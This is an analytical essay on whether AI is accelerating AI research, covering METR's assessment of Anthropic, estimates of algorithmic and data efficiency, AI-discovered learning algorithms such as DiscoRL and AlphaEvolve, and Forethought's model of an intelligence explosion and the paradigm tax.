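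The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted a trend to the scores of Anthropic's models and found that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

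When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another possibility it raised is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a worse guide to real progress.

The estimate also depends on models the public hasn't seen. Mowshowitz writes that an earlier estimate, from one of Anthropic's model reports, was about 1.7, and that recent internal models raised it to 1.9. He thinks someone looking only at the public models could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change in the rate of progress, but the internal models make that explanation harder to defend.

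Readers can't check most of the other evidence. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, including measurements of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

METR had some independence from Anthropic. According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies let it use their models for free. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

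The result still deserves a lot of weight, because METR had better access than any other outsider and some people who knew the field well had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. But the evidence for some speed-up is much stronger than the evidence for a factor of exactly two.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

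Anthropic could have sped up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring more people or buying more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thinks factors besides AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

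The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of the research itself. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the acceleration is the extra 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. On this reading, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the true rate is 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

Sources inside and outside Anthropic have published several much larger numbers. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal staff survey for its small sample, wording and coarse choice of answers. It also warned that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

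Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on research using several economic models, which all implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and some colleagues disagree. The estimate also assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025.

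Eight times as much code could mean only twice as much research. Suppose research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, with everything else unchanged. The cube root of eight is two, so output doubles. If half of the code is padding, the useful amount has only quadrupled, and output rises to about 1.6 times its earlier level.

| What grew | How many times | Source |
|---|---|---|
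| Speed at one's own work, in the view of staff | About 12 | Informal polls described by Brinsa |
| Code merged per day | 8 | Anthropic, cited by Kwa |
| A researcher's total output, thanks to coding agents | More than 2 | Kwa's estimate |
| Rate of improvement in benchmark scores | 1.9 | METR |

These figures have different starting points, so they don't form an exact sequence. But much of the difference arises because a researcher whose code is ready in an hour may still have to wait days for a training run, and because many of the extra experiments lead nowhere. By Amdahl's law, making 52% of the work 12 times as fast would make the whole project 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did that 52% instantly, the project would be only about 2.1 times as fast, unless AI also sped up the other 48%.

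### Why models can help so much and still fail alone

At Anthropic, people still supply much of what was missing in InnovationEval. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Now that AI writes the code, they try far more ideas. Researchers still choose which results to pursue, and can throw out a result if they notice it came from repeating the same run.

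Suppose one idea in 20 is useful, and an AI model lets a team test 20 ideas a week instead of five. If a person picks the ideas and checks the results, the team goes from one useful discovery a month to one a week. If the same model has to do everything, but its ideas are half as likely to be useful and it can't tell a real gain from a lucky one, the same number of experiments may produce nothing the team can trust.

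METR's findings fit this explanation. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make major advances in the central parts of model training on its own, though researchers had seen "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. Anthropic similarly writes, in an essay on AI that builds itself, that today's agents can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, but it describes agents that build and train new models as a future development. OpenAI is also trying to build an automated researcher, and Owen and Bye cite its account of its own research as part of the evidence that AI can already do many parts of a researcher's job.

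The acceleration is only weak evidence against premise 2, because METR compared people working with AI to people working with less AI, whereas premise 2 is about AI doing the whole job. The acceleration is also far below the tenfold gain that Forethought guesses people and AIs might achieve together at AI-human parity.

One METR finding counts against the premise more directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If weak learning were about to stop AI from contributing more, METR might have seen signs of it. But Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, and research could go several times faster before the parts that only people can do limited its speed.

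A company can meet Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" without having a single AI that could replace its best researcher. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold, which is part of Anthropic's safety policy, requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be the automation of research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found it plausible that the company's models from July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

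### Results that nobody can check automatically

Most of METR's evidence of acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers. In Epoch AI's own study of whether AI progress had sped up, the three measures that showed acceleration were also mostly about programming and mathematics, where RLVR works well. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed none. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools, so it is closer to AI research than a mathematics test is. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. Companies also hadn't focused their recent training on tasks without tools.

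On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's best-known chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The chart rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long each task takes a person. They added much longer tasks and some that depend more on judgment.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a story in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some AI abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. In one, they designed new tests of AI abilities, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

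This matters for Patel's case for automating AI research, which relies on good measures already existing. If AIs can't design new measures when the old ones stop being useful, people will still have to do that part of the research.

METR's result shows that current models are bad at designing tests, but not that today's training could never teach them to do it. Sceptics could say that inefficient learning matters here because a model would have to learn from a few examples. They could argue that no program can check whether a new test is useful, and that an expert can judge only so many designs. But a company could pay experts to rate several thousand designs and train a model on their ratings, as companies already do for other kinds of writing. It could also measure some of a test's value automatically, for example by checking whether the scores predict how well models do in real projects.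 If models were still bad at designing tests after such training, that would be much better evidence for premise 2 than anything METR or Epoch AI has published so far.

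## How quickly do learning algorithms improve?

Premise 4 says that a radically better learning algorithm is unlikely to appear within a few years. Some published rates of progress make this look wrong, but they describe computing power or money, while the sceptics' complaint is about data. At those rates, a 1,000-fold improvement would take 6.3 years at threefold a year, or 2.7 years at 13-fold a year.

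### How researchers measure progress

Researchers usually measure improvement in learning algorithms by the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. If a new training method reaches the same score as an old one with a third of the computing power, the efficiency gain is threefold. A company that finds such a method can train as if it had three times as many chips.

Most estimates compare models that companies have released. The simplest approach is to choose a score and measure how much less training compute later models needed to reach it. The result depends heavily on which models are available, as Anson Ho shows in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a 244-million-fold gain per year.

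In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems and estimated that pretraining becomes about three times as efficient each year. They assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that this assumption could make progress look as much as nine times as fast as it is.

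The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. Ho's own best guess is about tenfold for all of training, including post-training, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got 2.5-fold, but notes that the sources disagree by a factor of ten.

Human-led progress at these rates has also required a rapidly growing number of people. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so each doubling of research effort has brought roughly one doubling of efficiency. Companies can't more than double their staff every year indefinitely. If researchers find the easiest ideas first, progress will slow when hiring slows, unless AI takes over some of the work.

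### Better algorithms or better data?

Better algorithms and better training text can each raise a model's score without more computing power. Patel and Han separated these two effects in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, starts from a scrape of the whole web and uses a trained filter to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of recipes and datasets, then gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

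At the largest scale tested, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. If we compare the logarithms of the two gains, data accounts for about two thirds of the progress. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold gain we get by multiplying the separate gains.

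The largest of these runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a hundred-millionth of the 10²⁷ that Greenblatt expected for frontier models. Small models can't store much, so they benefit a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a very large model may do better with more text of lower quality. Patel and Han also think that newer recipes helped mainly by making large training runs possible, since older designs tended to become unstable or run out of memory. Tests on small models wouldn't show this benefit, so the share attributed to data may well be too high for frontier models.

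The study still shows how training can become more efficient without a better learning algorithm. A better filter changes the training data but not how the model learns from each page. Filtering also has a limit, because most of these datasets are selected from the same public archive of web pages. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes something similar in post-training in *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 Interconnects essay. He writes that developers had long used the same training objectives and improved their models mostly with cleverly chosen data from stronger models.

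### Improvements that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the transformer itself, gave only a 7.9-fold gain, although their separate gains multiplied to 21.7.

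Most of the missing progress seems to come from the transformer, because its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017. By Ho's reading of their results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the switch was worth 352 times. The Chinchilla advice on dividing a budget between model size and data was worth another 3.7 times, and everything else in their reconstruction was worth 2.6:

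352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

This averages about 2.1-fold a year over 11 years. The last factor alone, which covers the smaller improvements but not better data, averages only 9% a year.

A yearly rate of improvement also depends on how fast training runs grow and which algorithm is the baseline. Suppose companies train the same kind of transformer with more computing power each year, and nobody invents anything new. The transformer's efficiency would still rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because its advantage widens as the runs grow, but it wouldn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore be the growing benefit of two old inventions as training runs get larger.

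Genewein and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, crediting many small changes. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are more direct evidence, but they used models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Ho objects that the results for large models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

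*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were looking for them, as their computing power was growing throughout the period. If so, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers would find with a fixed stock of chips. The same could be true of data, which companies had little reason to use sparingly until recently.

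Forecasters who rely on published methods could also underestimate what the best company can already do, because companies keep some methods to themselves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) credits shared algorithmic improvements with only a 7.5-fold gain, during a period when the computing power behind frontier models grew nearly 5,000-fold. But developers' own technology made up to a 61-fold difference in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

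### Why scores have become so much cheaper

The 13-fold figure comes from Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), which tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. On average, the cost of a given score fell by 47% every quarter. It fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a score was first reached, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

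This is the price of running a finished model, so it can fall without any change in how models learn. Chips get cheaper, and engineers serve more users with each one. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can also charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that a similar set of prices fell by a factor of five to ten a year. After removing the effects of hardware and competition, it estimated an algorithmic gain of about a factor of three a year.

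Even that threefold gain may have little to do with learning from less data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that it comes mostly from distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute, but the original model first had to learn from its full dataset. Distilled models also do unusually well on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden*, so their scores can exaggerate how much less compute a given level of ability now requires.

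*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices fell much more slowly across the whole market. After adjusting for quality, the price per token fell about 2.1-fold a year over 2025 and 2026. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because the number of tokens reasoning models used per task rose faster than the price per token fell. The estimated yearly rate depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions had probably leaked into training data changed the rate by a factor of about 1.6, though it hardly changed the ranking of models.

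### What the rates imply for data

Training compute is closer to the sceptics' concern than price is, but it depends on model size as well as data. A better algorithm might cut the compute needed to reach a given score. If the company then shrinks the model and the data by the same factor, following the Chinchilla results, the data falls only by the square root of the saving in compute, so a threefold saving cuts the data by a factor of 1.7.

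| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Years to 1,000 times less compute or cost | Years to 1,000 times less data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small pretraining runs, with better data | 1.57 | 15.3 | 30.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, mostly without better data | 2.1 | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training | 10 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
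| Roodman and Bye | Price of running a model | 13 | 2.7 | Does not apply |

The last column is too optimistic wherever the gain came from better text, because it includes the effect of filtering the data as well as improvements in the algorithm. It could also be too pessimistic, because the usual measure would show no gain from a new method that needed a tenth of the data but the same total computing power. Such a method is exactly what the sceptics say is missing. The ensembles that Kim and colleagues trained are a small example, because they used extra computing power to get more out of a fixed amount of text.

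There is little direct evidence on whether learning algorithms have come to need less data. When Ho and his co-authors tried to break down past gains, most seemed to come from needing less data rather than from needing smaller models. Ho considers this weak evidence, because the margins of error are very wide and small changes to the method sometimes reversed the result. Cleaner training text would also produce the same pattern. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that the sample efficiency of training has improved much in recent years, and thinks that companies have mostly widened and improved their data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year.

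This supports premise 4 for refinements. The fastest published rates would close a large gap within a few years, but they don't measure the gap the sceptics have in mind.

### How long the last two leaps took

A radical improvement could make these averages irrelevant. The transformer and RLVR both developed from earlier ideas and spread quickly once a strong system existed.

| Stage | Transformer | RLVR |
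|---|---|---|
| Early form of the idea | September 2014: attention in a translation system | March 2022: STaR trains a model on its own reasoning when the answer is right |
| First strong system | June 2017: Google's translation model | September 2024: OpenAI's o1-preview |
| Other uses or developers | 2018: OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT | January to March 2025: reasoning models from DeepSeek, xAI, Anthropic and Google |
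| General use | By about 2020 for large language models | During 2025 |

The transformer took more than five years to go from an early idea to general use, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) took about three. RLVR probably spread faster because a company could apply it to a model it had already trained, while adopting the transformer required starting again with a new architecture. Companies also had far more money and staff by 2024.

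Only one company would need to make the new method work to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In both cases, a company did this less than three years after the early idea. An algorithm that produces a superhuman researcher in 2029 could therefore already be in a published paper that few people have noticed. In 2022, STaR was one of many papers on reasoning, and it was far from obvious that training on checked answers would transform the field.

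These leaps are smaller than they sound when measured in computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was equivalent to 7.2 times as much computing power, with a 95% range of 3.3 to 45.7, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. A later estimate that Ho cites puts the gain from the first reasoning models at about tenfold, although they cost more to run. At threefold a year, other improvements would match a tenfold leap in 2.1 years. At Patel and Han's slower rate, they would take 5.1 years to match it and 13 years to match the transformer's 352-fold gain at 2023 scale.

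So a few years of refinements could replace a leap only if the faster estimates are right, and the threefold estimate already includes the transformer's contribution. Computing power may also be the wrong measure of progress. Models learned to work through long problems through RLVR, and spending ten times as much on pretraining might not have had the same effect.

### What can two cases show?

Suppose we start counting in 2012, when deep learning began to dominate AI. By the end of 2026, there had been two radical improvements in 15 years. If such improvements arrive at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next three years is

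1 − e^(−3 × 2/15) ≈ 33%

This is close to the 25% that Astral Codex Ten gave for an advance as big as the transformer. But with only two cases, the rate is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about one such advance every 62 years to one every two years, which gives a three-year chance of 5% to 76%.

The count also depends partly on the definition. Adding generative pretraining, which OpenAI's GPT made popular in 2018, brings the count to three and raises the estimate to 45%. The rate is also probably not constant, since many more people now work on the problem, which could raise it, but researchers have already found the easier ideas, which could lower it.

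Neither leap clearly made training much more sample-efficient, which is a more serious difficulty for anyone hoping for a quick solution. RLVR can take hundreds of attempts at a single task. There may have been no leap in the past 15 years that let a model build skills into its weights from far fewer examples. That doesn't show that the next one is decades away. If such leaps came once every five years on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 15 years, and a 45% chance of seeing at least one in the next three.

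In-context learning is the closest thing to an exception. It became strong enough to attract wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, which OpenAI built mainly by making an existing kind of model much larger. So the biggest recent advance in learning from a few examples came from scaling up, without a new learning algorithm, which is another reason to doubt premise 3.

### Do leading researchers expect another breakthrough?

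Several well-known researchers have said that today's methods lack something important, but they disagree about how long it will take to find.

Ilya Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years. A few days later he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

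Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to fix the weaknesses of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning. He had found coding agents of little use for his own project that autumn, but by February 2026 he was writing that they had begun to work in December. This was a large change in his view of coding, the part of an AI researcher's job that current training suits best, but it did not concern continual learning.

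Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that scaling might be enough for artificial general intelligence, but that he suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. The next month, he put the chance of reaching it by the end of the decade at 50%. Yann LeCun said in January 2025 that the current kind of language model had perhaps three to five years left before a new paradigm replaced it. He left Meta later that year to work on one.

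Hassabis and LeCun therefore support premise 3 more than premise 4. Both think a new idea is probably or certainly necessary, and both have given dates of around 2030 or earlier for the result. Sutskever's range begins in 2030 and Karpathy's decade ends in 2035, so only these two lend much support to the view that the next few years are too soon. All four were talking about general intelligence or useful agents, which may need more than AI research does.

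Lambert is more sceptical. He wrote in 2025 that nobody knew which paradigm would follow reasoning models, and that rapid trial and error on narrow scores was unlikely to produce the kind of idea that led to GPT-3 or o1. In September 2026, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten told Patel that much depends on how far the present combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large, there are more improvements to find, but companies could also spend years refining an approach that never closes it.

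Others, including Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, expect refinements to be enough for the first AI researchers. In November 2026, Patel said that a system like GPT-7 or GPT-8 might be good enough at AI research to produce as much progress in one year as there had been between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

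## Could the first AI researchers find the missing algorithms themselves?

The historical rates behind premise 4 come from research led by people. If AIs speed up that research, the next radical improvement could arrive sooner. Two radical improvements in 15 years imply a 33% chance of another within three years. That chance would rise to 55% if research went twice as fast throughout those three years, and to 70% if it went three times as fast.

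Forethought expects progress in three phases. First, companies scale up today's methods until their AIs match human researchers. Then, in a software intelligence explosion inside a data centre, the AIs become far better at AI research and find a learning algorithm that needs few examples. Finally, companies deploy AI widely, and it learns thousands of jobs from data about each one.

Forethought concedes that a lack of data could delay the first phase. There is plenty of code to learn from, but few records of good research taste. If skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly to other tasks, a company may have to build practice data for most parts of a researcher's job. The sceptics' argument is about the first phase, so the prospect of finding a better algorithm in the second does not answer it unless the search can start early.

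### Would an algorithm found in a data centre work elsewhere?

AIs in a data centre would develop a new learning algorithm mostly on code, mathematics and simulated tasks. The algorithm could still work on real-world tasks, because learning algorithms transfer much better than the models they produce. Forethought gives the example of human learning, which evolution shaped for life on the savannah and which people now use for string theory. A company could also test for transfer directly, which evolution never did. It could develop algorithms on coding problems, try them on an unfamiliar video game, accounting software and an old government IT system, and keep only the algorithms that work on all of them.

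The best evidence that AI could find the missing algorithms comes from DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind project in which a machine found the learning rule. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the rule that turns an agent's experience into changes to its network. In DiscoRL, a second network instead produced the targets that agents learned from (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). The researchers trained many agents this way and adjusted the second network to raise their scores.

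One version, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the article, gives its average Atari score as 13.86, higher than earlier human-designed rules scored. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which were not used to discover it. A later version, discovered on a more varied set of environments, did even better.

All of these are computer games, so the result supports transfer between digital tasks more than transfer to a hospital or a factory. DiscoRL also didn't save much data. *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeated the procedure on a much smaller budget, puts the experience used to produce Disco57 at about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total. Individual agents trained for 20 million to 200 million steps, whereas EfficientZero V2 had only 100,000 interactions per game.

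Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that AIs in a data centre could tell a good learning algorithm from one that merely scores well. He argues that AIs become good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs companies have descriptions of the work but no record of anyone doing it. Better sample efficiency does not help when there are no relevant examples. Practising in simulations would require the AIs to judge success at tasks they do not yet understand. Even in programming, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark.

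This is a serious objection to the idea that automated AI research would quickly produce an AI that could run a large company. It is a much weaker objection to quickly producing an AI researcher, because AI research takes place in the data centre, where the AIs can train a model with a new algorithm and see how well it learns. Reed's point about judging continual-learning algorithms still partly applies, since an AI company would need varied problems to test them on. But Forethought's list of unfamiliar software and games is a plausible start, and the company's own research projects would add more.

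For the other jobs, Forethought proposes collecting the data after the explosion. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. This would give the AI the real-world practice Reed asks for, but only if employers agreed to share the recordings.

### What have AIs discovered so far?

Language models now write new algorithms as code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, does this. A person supplies instructions, a working program and an evaluator that scores results. A language model proposes changes to the program, the system runs each new version, and the best correct versions become starting points for further changes. The system also keeps some variety among these starting points so that it does not settle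 on one approach too early.

According to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find a learning algorithm called VAD-CFR for games with hidden information, such as poker. Like related algorithms, VAD-CFR learns from regret, which is how much better a player would have done with a different choice. It adjusts how quickly old regrets lose influence based on how unstable learning has been.

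Two systems have worked on methods closer to those in language models. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) searched for architectures and reinforcement learning algorithms. *OPTScientist* (2026) searched for better optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. It evolved short programs in a restricted language and extended the language when the search needed new operations.

| System | What it found | Reported gain |
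|---|---|---|
| DiscoRL | A reinforcement learning rule | Higher Atari score than rules designed by people |
| AlphaEvolve | VAD-CFR, for games with hidden information | Better than the leading existing methods |
| ASI-Evolve | 105 architectures that beat DeltaNet, an alternative to the standard transformer | 0.97 points for the best one, nearly three times a recent human gain |
| ASI-Evolve | Reinforcement learning algorithms for language models | Up to 12.5 points over GRPO on one set of mathematics problems, and 5 on another |
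| OPTScientist | An optimizer called RS-MR | Better pretraining results than Muon, a strong recent optimizer, with similar memory use |

The gain over GRPO is the most relevant, since GRPO is a common form of RLVR. But it is the largest of several gains, and mathematics competitions have few problems, so it may be partly due to chance. The architecture result may also be partly due to chance, because it is the best of the 1,350 candidates that ASI-Evolve generated. If all the candidates were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best would still score about one point above the average. A company would want to train the winner again before relying on it.

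An AI researcher would also want to test a new learning rule at full size. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, warns that a rule found on small models may not suit large ones, where the gradients and hardware limits differ.

People still do much of the work around these searches. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The classifier closed about half of the gap between a simple design's error rate and the best possible one. In a typical project, researchers first built the test environment and ran a small search. When results on new data were worse than the score AlphaEvolve was optimising, they worked out why, then ran a larger search and fixed whatever slowed it down.

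By the standard used here, everything in the table is a refinement, except possibly DiscoRL. None of these methods lets a language model build a skill into its weights from far fewer examples. Some searches are now more ambitious. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) points out that earlier automated searches could only explore options their designers had defined, whereas a language model can propose any idea it can put into words. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) instructs a model to invent an algorithm outside the main existing families. This search is closer to the kind that could overturn premise 4.

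### How capable must the first AIs be?

The reply that AI researchers could find the missing algorithm themselves would be circular if only superhuman researchers could find it. Forethought avoids this by starting its intelligence explosion when AIs only match human researchers. In Forethought's account, people would keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data. AIs working alone would have to get through those parts by constant checking and very long reasoning. This would slow them down a lot, but their speed and numbers in the rest of the research would make up for it.

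Its estimate of the combined speed is rough. If AIs increase the thinking that goes into research tenfold, and research output grows with the square root of that thinking because experiments also need chips, then software progress becomes about three times (√10) as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a problem such as data-inefficient learning would take people five years to solve without AI help. To solve it within three years, AIs would have to make the search 1.7 times as fast. If it would take people 15 years, the top of the guessed range, AIs would have to make the search five times as fast, which is more than Forethought expects at parity.

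So to undermine premise 4, the AIs only have to multiply what people achieve on learning algorithms by between two and five, which doesn't require them to be superhuman or even at parity with people. In practice, they have to carry out most experiments correctly, report the results honestly and propose enough good ideas for people to choose from. If people still do 20% of the work themselves, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to fivefold, and if they do 40%, the limit is 2.5-fold.

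METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the lower end is already within reach. AI's share of the work is also growing quickly. Patel reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That summer, the top 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000.

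But these figures cover all kinds of work on models, and the search for a new way of learning may speed up less. In InnovationEval, agents working alone failed to match a much smaller invention, which is a reason to expect this. Forethought also defines parity by how fast AIs could make one year's worth of progress. AIs could meet that test through refinements and then get stuck on a problem that takes people five years.

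A reader commenting on Forethought's essay argues that research taste goes out of date as the field moves, and that keeping it current requires learning from the few big results each year. If only people can do that, AIs will speed up everything except the choice of direction. The commenter thinks there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion is difficult or impossible before AIs learn about as efficiently as people. That would restore premise 2 for the explosion, but AIs could still speed up research threefold with people choosing the direction.

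### The paradigm tax

Discovery also makes some of an AI's knowledge obsolete. Suppose an AI at parity invents an architecture that beats the transformer. It became good at research by training on millions of posts about transformers, a huge amount of code using them, and practice tasks that companies built around them. But the only material on the new architecture is the AI's own report and some code.

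The company now uses the new architecture for its next model, which it assigns to improve that architecture further. When a training run becomes unstable, the model has learned dozens of remedies that work for transformers, but some of them make the problem worse here. A good human researcher would work out what was different after a few failures, but the model needs many more examples. It may therefore do worse than people at this work, even though its predecessor matched them on transformers.

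Adding the report to the training data would not help much, because models did not master the transformer from the 2017 paper alone but also needed tutorials, forum answers and working programs that showed it in many settings. The company can have its AIs produce similar material by running the new architecture in thousands of experiments, writing up what went wrong and building new practice tasks. *Continually self-improving AI* found that models can acquire new knowledge from synthetic text, so this should work to some extent. But producing the material takes computing power away from research, and Forethought notes that text written by AIs often teaches less well than text written by people.

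Forethought calls this extra cost the paradigm tax. A company could avoid it by staying with the transformer, but would give up the better architecture.

Forethought thinks progress will slow but not stop if AIs need a large body of human writing to learn each new technique, because each technique brings a similar delay. In its example, an intelligence explosion takes four months to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every step takes 50% longer, the two stages take six months and 1.5 months, so the second is still shorter. The delay disappears once AIs can learn new techniques without so much human writing. People face a similar delay, since nobody has ten years' experience with a brand-new method.

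Training data quality causes a second slowdown. Once models are better than the human experts who supply the data, AIs will have to create better examples than any that exist, which is harder. Forethought would be surprised if the two slowdowns together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

The reasoning is sound for an explosion that is well under way, but weaker at the start. AIs that have only just reached parity have no margin, so a 50% slowdown would put them below it again. The slowdown could also be large then, since models in InnovationEval had trouble even with SDPO, which is only a refinement. People would have to take back some of the work until the AIs caught up.

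### When does progress accelerate?

Whether automated research speeds up or fades away depends on r, the return to software research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r as how many times AI software doubles in effectiveness when the total research done so far doubles. With software that is twice as effective, a company can do twice as much AI research on the same chips.

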